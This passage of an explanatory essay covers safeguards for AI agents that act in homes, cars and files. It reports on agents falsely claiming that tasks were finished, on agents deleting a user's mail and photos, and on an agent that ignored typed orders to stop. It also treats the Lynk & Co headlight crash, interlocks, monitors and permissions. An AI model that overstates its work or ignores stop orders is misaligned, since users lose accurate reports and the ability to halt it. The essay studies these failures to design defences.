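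In other cases the agent does real work that doesn't achieve the user's aim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examined overstated what the work had accomplished. One agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested only 100 results, so nothing changed for the user.

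An agent can also rely on a false signal from another system. To make browser tasks harder, *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) faked a message confirming that a shop had accepted a return. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the task finished without opening the order to check. Across the altered tasks, four of the six agents that worked from the text of web pages reported completion in at least 99% of runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 reported completion in about 65% of runs, but more than half of those runs had failed too. Ordinary tasks should produce far fewer false reports.

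Training may encourage these claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that developers reward models for appearing to finish, because raters can't always tell a finished job from a claim that it is finished. An honest report of partial work might score lower. The paper doesn't test this explanation. The word "completed" may also be ambiguous. In an experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% after a change that included reassigning responsibility for the task. Some models may have used "completed" to mean that they had nothing left to do, even if the user's task was unfinished.

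*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes simulated robots that reported success without making any progress, and others that reached the goal but failed to report it. One model reached the goal in 399 runs and failed to report it in 201 of them. In most of those 201, it kept moving around. An owner who hears nothing may repeat the request, which is harmless if the request was to close a door, but could lead to overfeeding if it was to feed the cat.

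A report is more reliable if the software checks the device or file again after acting and describes what it finds. The woman in the garden learns much more from "The bedroom ceiling light is off and the bedside lamp is still on" than from "done". After requesting a return, the software should look up the order, since the shop's reply may be wrong.

### Which actions to confirm

A system can ask the user to confirm every command, ask only when the action is irreversible or a mistake would be harmful, or act at once and offer an easy undo. Suppose a household gives 10,000 commands, of which 500 would be harmful if misread, and the system misreads 2% of both the harmful kind and the rest. It then misreads 200 commands, and ten of those mistakes are harmful.

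| Policy | Prompts | Misreadings carried out | Of these, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything, user catches 70% | 10,000 | 60 | 3 |
| Confirm everything, user catches 13.6% | 10,000 | 173 | about 9 |
| Confirm costly commands only, user catches 70% | 500 | 193 | 3 |
| Act at once | 0 | 200 | 10 |

Confirming only the commands where a mistake would be serious prevents as many serious mistakes as confirming every command with an attentive user, and uses a twentieth of the prompts. It lets through 190 minor mistakes, such as turning off the wrong lamp, which the user can usually see and reverse. The example assumes that people stay more attentive when prompts are rare, which is likely but not established. Even if they do, they may catch fewer than the assumed 70% of mistakes.

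A system can act immediately when it controls a lamp in the same room, because the user sees the result sooner than she could have answered a prompt. Acting immediately isn't suitable for sending a message to a colleague or operating a front door that she can't see from her desk, because she may not notice a mistake in time to undo it.

Users seem to want to delegate routine steps but make decisions themselves when the consequences are hard to reverse. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* expressed this preference, and one asked for the top three choices instead of a finished decision. In the accounts that Mittal and colleagues collected, complaints that an agent took a consequential step without asking were more than three times as common as complaints that it asked unnecessarily.

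It is hard to decide which commands could do serious harm. Switching off a socket matters little if it feeds a lamp but can spoil food if it feeds a freezer, and the two commands differ only in the socket's name. An agent's own judgement is unreliable here, because the misreading that leads to a bad action can also make that action look safe. Claude described the folder of Davidov's family photos as supposed to be empty, so a rule that exempted empty folders would have allowed the deletion unless the software had first counted the files.

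## Checks, interlocks and ways back

People can approve wrong plans, and an agent that has misread a request may also misjudge how dangerous the resulting action is. Ordinary software can check the action without relying on the person or the agent. One check is an interlock, a fixed rule outside the language model that blocks an action when it would be dangerous. A microwave oven's interlock cuts the power when somebody opens the door. In February 2026, a car in China turned out to have no interlock between its voice assistant and its headlights.

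### Headlights off on a dark motorway

On 25 February, a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV, was on an unlit highway at night when someone in the car told the voice assistant to "turn off all reading lights". According to Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese motoring news service, the system interpreted this as a command to turn off all the vehicle's lights. The headlights went out along with the cabin lamps. The driver tried several times to turn them back on by voice, without success, and the car hit a guardrail. Nobody was injured.

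A video of the crash spread quickly online. The next day Mu Jun, a sales executive at Lynk & Co, apologised and announced that the company had already changed the software. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) quotes him as saying that the headlights could now "only be turned off manually while the vehicle is in motion". Internet Info Agency reports that the update went to every Z20 over the internet and installed automatically.

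Accounts of the crash differ on who gave the command. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that the driver did, while Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) attributes it to a passenger. The difference matters because, if Gasgoo is right, the person who gave the command was not the one who needed to see the road.

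The reports also differ on the assistant's reply when the driver asked for light. InsideEVs gives it as "operation could not be completed". In Soha's *Một chiếc xe điện tại Trung Quốc vừa gặp tai nạn* (2026), a Vietnamese account, the assistant replied that it could not do this while the car was moving. If that account is right, the car had a rule that prevented the driver from turning the headlights on while moving but allowed turning them off.

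It is also unclear what the driver could have done by hand. Auto.cz's *Pozor na to, co v autě říkáte*, a Czech report, says the Z20's light controls are in the touchscreen. But owners told Gasgoo that pulling and holding the high-beam lever forces the lights back on. The driver may therefore have been able to restore the lights, but only if he knew about the lever and thought of it in time.

### The same command in other cars

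Owners of other cars soon tried similar commands on the road. The table gives the results reported in Internet Info Agency's *Multiple Smart Car Brands Exposed for Voice-Activated Headlight Malfunction* (2026). The tests were informal, so the results may not hold for every model or software version.

| Car | Response to a voice command to turn off the lights |
|---|---|
| Zeekr | Turned off the headlights while driving when told "turn off all lights" |
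| Deepal S05 | Turned off the exterior lights at once, on the same command |
| Tesla | Told the driver to park first |
| Xiaomi | Required the car to be in Park |
| XPeng | Obeyed only through a shortcut that the owner had set up |

Zeekr's customer service said that its cars normally accept such a command only in Park, but the owners found otherwise. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Most cars blocked an explicit request to turn off the headlights, but some models accepted a vaguer one about "all lights". The makers had apparently blocked one command but not another that controlled the same lamps.

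An interlock is harder to bypass at the last step before the headlights switch off, because every command to switch them off has to pass it, whether spoken or chosen from a menu. Zeekr has since improved how its cars interpret vague commands, according to Internet Info Agency. That should make misreadings rarer, but it doesn't remove the need for the interlock.

### Misreading, missing interlock, failed recovery

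The crash involved three separate faults. The assistant misread the request, nothing checked the resulting command against the car's speed and the darkness outside, and the driver couldn't turn the lights back on in time.

Better language understanding would make the misreading less likely. An interlock would have made it harmless by keeping the headlights on when the reading lamps went out. A quick way to restore the lights would have shortened the time in darkness whatever the cause, even one the engineers had not foreseen. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 80 metres in the three seconds a spoken request might take to say and process, and this driver had to ask more than once.

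Lynk & Co's update adds the missing interlock for voice commands. Mu Jun didn't mention a faster way to turn the lights back on in the statement.

### Does the command exist?

The simplest automatic check compares a command with a list of what the home contains. Hewitt calls hers a gatekeeper. It consists of a file that describes the home and a short program that examines every change the language model proposes:

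1. It looks for the device in the file and rejects the change if the device isn't there.
2. It checks that the device has the setting in question, such as brightness or temperature.
3. It checks the value. Some settings have a list of options, such as "locked" and "unlocked". Others have a range and a step size, such as 14 to 35 degrees in steps of half a degree for the heating.
4. It passes the permitted changes to the devices and blocks the rest.

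A heating setting of 21.5 degrees would pass, while 21.3 and 95 would fail. The program always gives the same result for the same command, but a language model may not.

Hewitt played 390 recorded commands to a complete assistant built on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the gatekeeper intervened in 35 of them. In 16 cases the model had chosen an option that the device didn't offer, in 12 it had invented a setting, in five the value was out of range, and in two the device didn't exist. The system as a whole handled 82% of the commands correctly. The other 70 or so still ended with the wrong result or none, because checking a command against a list of devices can't detect that the user meant a different lamp.

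Some of the blocked commands were nearly right. When a user asked to lock the bay window, the model proposed the state "locked" for a window that could only be open or closed. Closing it would probably have satisfied the user. Hewitt suggests returning such errors to the model for another try, matching similar names, or moving a value to the nearest one allowed. The last option can be risky, because it would have changed an air-conditioning setting of 95 degrees, which her gatekeeper rightly blocked, to 35.

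The gatekeeper can also approve one part of a command and block another. This works well for "turn on the lamp and the fan", because a lamp is useful without a fan. But if a user says "open the flue and light the fire" and the flue is missing from the file, the gatekeeper would keep the flue shut and still allow the fire to be lit. When one action makes another safe, the check should accept or reject them together.

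### A language model in front of the check

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*, describe DS-IA, a system that combines a language model's judgement with a fixed check. The model first compares the request with the current state of the home and labels it valid, invalid or mixed. The system rejects invalid requests at once. For the others, the model writes commands, and a fixed program checks that the room exists, the device is in that room and the device has the required function. The program doesn't check values, so it wouldn't stop a setting of 95 degrees.

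In one example, a request covers three devices: a reading lamp in the bedroom, the lock on the front door, and a kitchen dehumidifier that doesn't exist. DS-IA turns on the lamp, locks the door and reports that it couldn't find the dehumidifier.

Jin and colleagues tested DS-IA on instructions from *HomeBench*, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the share of instructions that DS-IA handled entirely correctly, alongside the share for the same model given four examples and run without the two stages.

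| Instruction | Model alone | DS-IA |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 67.0% | 50.4% |
| Invalid, one device | 14.1% | 87.0% |
| Valid, several devices | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| Invalid, several devices | 0.0% | 38.5% |
| Mixed, several devices | 0.5% | 24.5% |

DS-IA is far better than the model alone at rejecting impossible requests, but it fails on about half of the valid commands for a single device, which are probably the most common kind in a home. Which system gets more single-device commands right depends on how often people ask for the impossible. If q is the share of these commands that are impossible, the model alone gets 67.0(1 − q) + 14.1q per cent right and DS-IA gets 50.4(1 − q) + 87.0q. DS-IA does better only when q is above about 18.5%. In the test, 38.6% of all instructions were invalid. Few households would ask for missing devices that often, so DS-IA might well get fewer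 of their simple commands right than the model alone.

Some errors do more harm than others, so a count of correct answers isn't enough to judge a system. When a lamp command fails, the user can repeat it or use the switch. But if someone asks for a device that isn't there and the system changes something in another room instead, they may not find out.

Most of the improvement over the plain model on impossible requests seems to come from the second stage, though Jin and colleagues credit the first. In their comparison on a set of 1,000 tasks, the system rejected 83.3% of impossible single-device commands without the first stage and 88.7% with it. The first stage also nearly doubled the text the model had to process, from 3.0 to 5.8 million tokens, but the researchers argue that reading text costs much less than writing it.

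The two-stage design did reduce unnecessary questions. For instance, when a bedroom has two lamps and one is already on, DS-IA takes "turn on the lamp" to mean the other one. On 50 other tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, DS-IA completed 71% of the clear tasks without asking the user, compared with 43% for an earlier system that looked things up step by step. Both systems correctly asked for clarification in 75% of the ambiguous tasks.

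### A rule for the headlights

A list of permitted values can't protect a driver, because "off" is a permitted value for headlights. The check has to take the situation into account. In the temporal logic introduced with the heating rules, the requirement that headlights stay on while the car moves in the dark is:

G((moving ∧ dark) → headlights on)

Engineers first have to tie each term to a measurement. "Moving" could mean a wheel speed above zero, and "dark" could mean an outside light sensor reading below a set level. "Headlights on" should mean that current is flowing through the lamps. If it meant only that the last command was "on", the rule would count as satisfied even if both bulbs were dead.

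The software can then work out the result of each command in a plan before carrying the plan out. Suppose the car is moving in the dark with its headlights on, and the assistant has turned a request into two commands, one to turn off the reading lamps and one to turn off the headlights. The software allows the first because the headlights would stay on. It blocks the second because the car would then be moving in the dark with its headlights off, which would break the rule.

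A safety check on a plan has to examine the state after every step, not just at the end. A plan that turns off all of a car's lights and then turns the headlights back on ends in a permitted state, but the driver can't see the road in between.

Checking commands is still not enough, because a car can enter the forbidden state without any command to the headlights:

| Change | State before | Response |
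|---|---|---|
| A command turns the headlights off | Moving, dark, headlights on | Block the command |
| The car enters a tunnel | Moving, light, headlights off | Turn the headlights on |
| The car pulls away at night | Stationary, dark, headlights off | Turn the headlights on first |
| Both headlights fail | Moving, dark, headlights on | Warn the driver and use any lamps that still work |

The car needs a monitor, a program that keeps checking the rule while the car runs, to handle both the tunnel and the failed lamps. In the tunnel, the monitor can switch on the lights. When the lamps fail, no command can satisfy the rule, so the engineers have to decide beforehand what the car should do.

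A monitor can detect that an "always" rule has failed, because the rule becomes false at a particular moment. But if a rule says only that the headlights must "eventually" come back on after the driver asks, a monitor can never establish that it has failed, because the headlights might still come on a minute later. A useful recovery rule therefore needs a deadline, such as half a second after the request.

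The rule can also stop a driver from doing something sensible, such as pulling up to the house without headlights to avoid waking a baby. Lynk & Co's rule allows this because people can still turn the lights off by hand, but it is stricter in that it blocks the voice command in daylight too. Treating hand and voice differently makes sense because an assistant can mistake "reading lights" for "all lights", while a dedicated headlight switch doesn't have to interpret anything.

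### Rules for robots and for plans by non-experts

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same method to robots that take their plans from a language model. A person states in ordinary language what the robot must not do, and the software translates this into temporal logic and checks each action the model proposes against it. If an action would break a rule, the software removes it and explains the conflict so the model can propose another. The researchers tested the system in a simulated home and on a real robot, and report that it followed even complex constraints.

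*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) is for people who ask a language model to plan everyday activities. It translates the user's conditions into formal rules, and sliders let the user set how strictly each one applies. A program called a model checker then searches for any way the plan could break those rules. Twelve people tried it, and their ratings of plan quality, usability and satisfaction improved. Ratings from such a small group don't show how many bad plans the system would prevent.

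The guarantee in both systems covers only what happens after the translation. If the software turns "never leave the stove on when nobody is in the kitchen" into a rule about nobody being in the house, it will reliably enforce the wrong rule. Tests of nl2spec showed that such errors are not rare.

### Permitted, but not wanted

A check can prove that an action obeys the written rules, but not that the user wanted it. When Hewitt tested the Qwen model without the gatekeeper, it responded to one command by turning on the security camera, locking the front door and setting the garage door to "unlocked". Its explanation was "Enabled security measures to guard the home." All three devices exist and each value is on its device's list, so the gatekeeper would have passed the whole response.

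Hewitt could add a rule that the assistant must never unlock the garage. That would prevent this error, but it would also stop an owner with her arms full of shopping from opening the garage by voice. A rule that allows unlocking only when she has just arrived home would be better, but somebody would have to anticipate every other good reason to open it.

Jin and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asked to set the dehumidifier in the store room to zero, but the room had none. The older system they used for comparison adjusted the dehumidifier in the study instead, a command that checks on the room, device and function would all accept. DS-IA rejected the request because the language model in its first stage detected that the store room had no dehumidifier, but that model can't guarantee it will catch such mistakes.

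A permitted setting can also be unsafe. Hewitt's file allows the heating to go up to 35 degrees, which would be dangerous in a baby's room. Her claim that the gatekeeper guarantees safety holds only for dangers that somebody has written into the file.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Since nobody can write a rule against every unwanted action, designers also have to limit how much damage one action can do. An operating system or a mail service can deny an agent permission to delete, and the denial holds even if the agent misreads or loses an instruction. Summer Yue had asked her mail agent only to suggest what to delete. The agent needed only permission to read her mail for that, and with only that permission it could not have emptied her inbox.

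Permissions work best when they cover only what the task needs and expire when it ends. An agent that sorts photos could have access to a copy of the picture folder for one afternoon, but no access to the tax records. The permission should apply to a file's actual location rather than the path the agent uses. Otherwise, the agent could leave the permitted folder by following a link like the ones that caused a developer to lose 48,000 files. However, narrow permissions interrupt people with requests for more access, and many will eventually grant access to everything.

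If an agent needs to delete files, the system can make it do so in stages. The agent moves the files to a holding folder, and the system records where they came from and shows the user how many there are and how much space they take up. The system deletes them only after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and the agent has no permission to empty the folder sooner. This frees no disk space until then and is a poor way to get rid of confidential documents. It also doesn't protect a photo that another file of the same name has overwritten, so the storage has to keep earlier versions as well.

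The user still needs a separate backup in case the agent deletes files without using the holding folder. The backup should require login details that the agent doesn't have.

Undo in a home is easier to build but restores less. Before each change, the assistant stores the old settings, so "undo" can return a lamp to 40% and not just turn it on. But it restores only the device, and what happened in the meantime may be permanent:

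| Action | What the system can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocking the front door | The lock | Security while the door was open to anyone |
| Turning off the freezer | The cold | Food that has thawed |
| Sending an email | The message, if the service hasn't released it yet | Privacy, once someone has read it |
| Deleting files that have a separate backup | The files as they were at the last backup | Changes made since then |
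| Dropping a glass | Nothing | The glass |
| Turning off headlights at speed | The light | Anything the car has already hit |

A delay can make some of these actions reversible. A mail service that holds each message for 30 seconds gives the sender time to notice a wrong recipient. The same delay would not help with a robot about to knock over a glass, unless the robot shows its planned movement during the wait and somebody is watching.

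### Stopping, and controls for the hand

A command to stop should not have to pass through the language model that is causing the trouble. Yue's typed orders did not stop her agent, and a speech recogniser may miss a spoken "stop". A robot therefore needs a stop button that acts directly on its motors, with voice as an additional way to stop it.

Designers also have to decide which state is safe for each device, because turning a device off is not always safe. A heater should usually go off when its controller fails, but a freezer should stay on, and so should the headlights of a moving car. A robot that stops must not drop what it is holding. For some devices the safe state depends on the danger, so a locked front door keeps out a burglar but can trap people in a fire.

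A physical control also has to be easy to find. In 2026 China's market regulator oversaw a recall of four million cars because people inside might struggle to find the emergency door release, according to The Next Web's *A rethink for China's carmakers as regulators tell them to fix quality* (2026). A high-beam lever that restores the headlights only when held has a similar fault if experienced owners are the only people who know about it.

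### What the law requires of cars

China is bringing back physical controls by law. The crash did not prompt this, as Internet Info Agency had reported on the draft standard ten days earlier, on 15 February 2026. The agency listed the standard's aims as clearer symbols, less user confusion and safer design. It replaces a 2016 standard on how carmakers mark their controls, according to IGARR's *China* (2026).

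The new standard, GB 4094-2026, requires physical controls for 19 functions, according to The Next Web. Each control must measure at least 10 millimetres square, stay in a fixed position and work without power. The requirements apply from July 2027 to new models submitted for approval, and from January 2028 to models already approved. The standard seems to have become final only recently, since Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) still described it as a draft twelve days before The Next Web's report.

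Headlights may not be among the 19 functions. The Next Web lists gear selection, wipers, hazard lights and the switch that turns off driver assistance. GoAuto's *China to mandate physical buttons* (2026), which describes the draft, lists "lighting" but specifies only indicators and hazard lights. All About Industries' *China Prescribes Haptic Controls in the Cockpit* puts indicators, hazard lights and the horn under the same heading. None of these reports gives the complete list.

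Even a compulsory headlight switch would only have let the driver turn the lights back on. It would not have stopped the assistant from turning them off, and nothing in these accounts of the standard forbids turning headlights off by voice command.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, asks carmakers in its 2026 protocol to provide physical controls for the indicators, hazard lights, horn, wipers and emergency call. Headlights are not on this list either. A carmaker that ignores the protocol loses a star but can still sell the car, whereas in China it cannot sell a model that fails the standard.

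Lynk & Co could add its interlock to every Z20 within a day through a software update, but a later update could remove it just as fast. The Next Web reports that a Chinese inspection campaign that began on 27 August 2026 bars carmakers from changing a vehicle's technical parameters over the air after officials have sealed the test samples. European rules require the maker to assess whether an update changes what the authorities approved.

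People also disagree about whether an update was an adequate response to the crash. Zhang Xiang of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association told Global Times that the incident was better seen as a stage in the development of such cars than as a failure of product quality. Other observers called for a formal recall. The update reached owners sooner than a workshop repair could have, but a recall would also have put the defect on public record.

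Lei Wen, a lawyer in Guangdong, told Gasgoo that the car's owner could sue the manufacturer and the seller under Article 1203 of China's Civil Code if a court regarded the fault and the lack of a physical emergency control as a product defect. A complete manual with proper warnings could reduce the manufacturer's liability, but would be of little use to a driver who has a few seconds to remember which lever to hold.

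### What the law requires of machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, applies from 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January). It covers many industrial and service robots but excludes road vehicles and many household appliances, so it will matter more for robots at work than for voice assistants at home.

The Regulation requires manufacturers to adapt the interface to operators' foreseeable characteristics. If a machine has some autonomy and its behaviour can evolve by itself, it must also, where relevant, respond appropriately to people, for example in words or gestures. It must tell operators, in a form they can understand, what it is going to do and why. The Regulation therefore requires something like a preview for some machines, but doesn't prescribe its form.

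The control system must also prevent reasonably foreseeable human error from creating a hazard. A badly worded order is surely foreseeable when a machine takes orders in ordinary language, so a manufacturer could hardly blame the operator's phrasing for an accident. Most machines need an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. The manufacturer may not substitute it for other protection, and releasing the button must not restart the machine.
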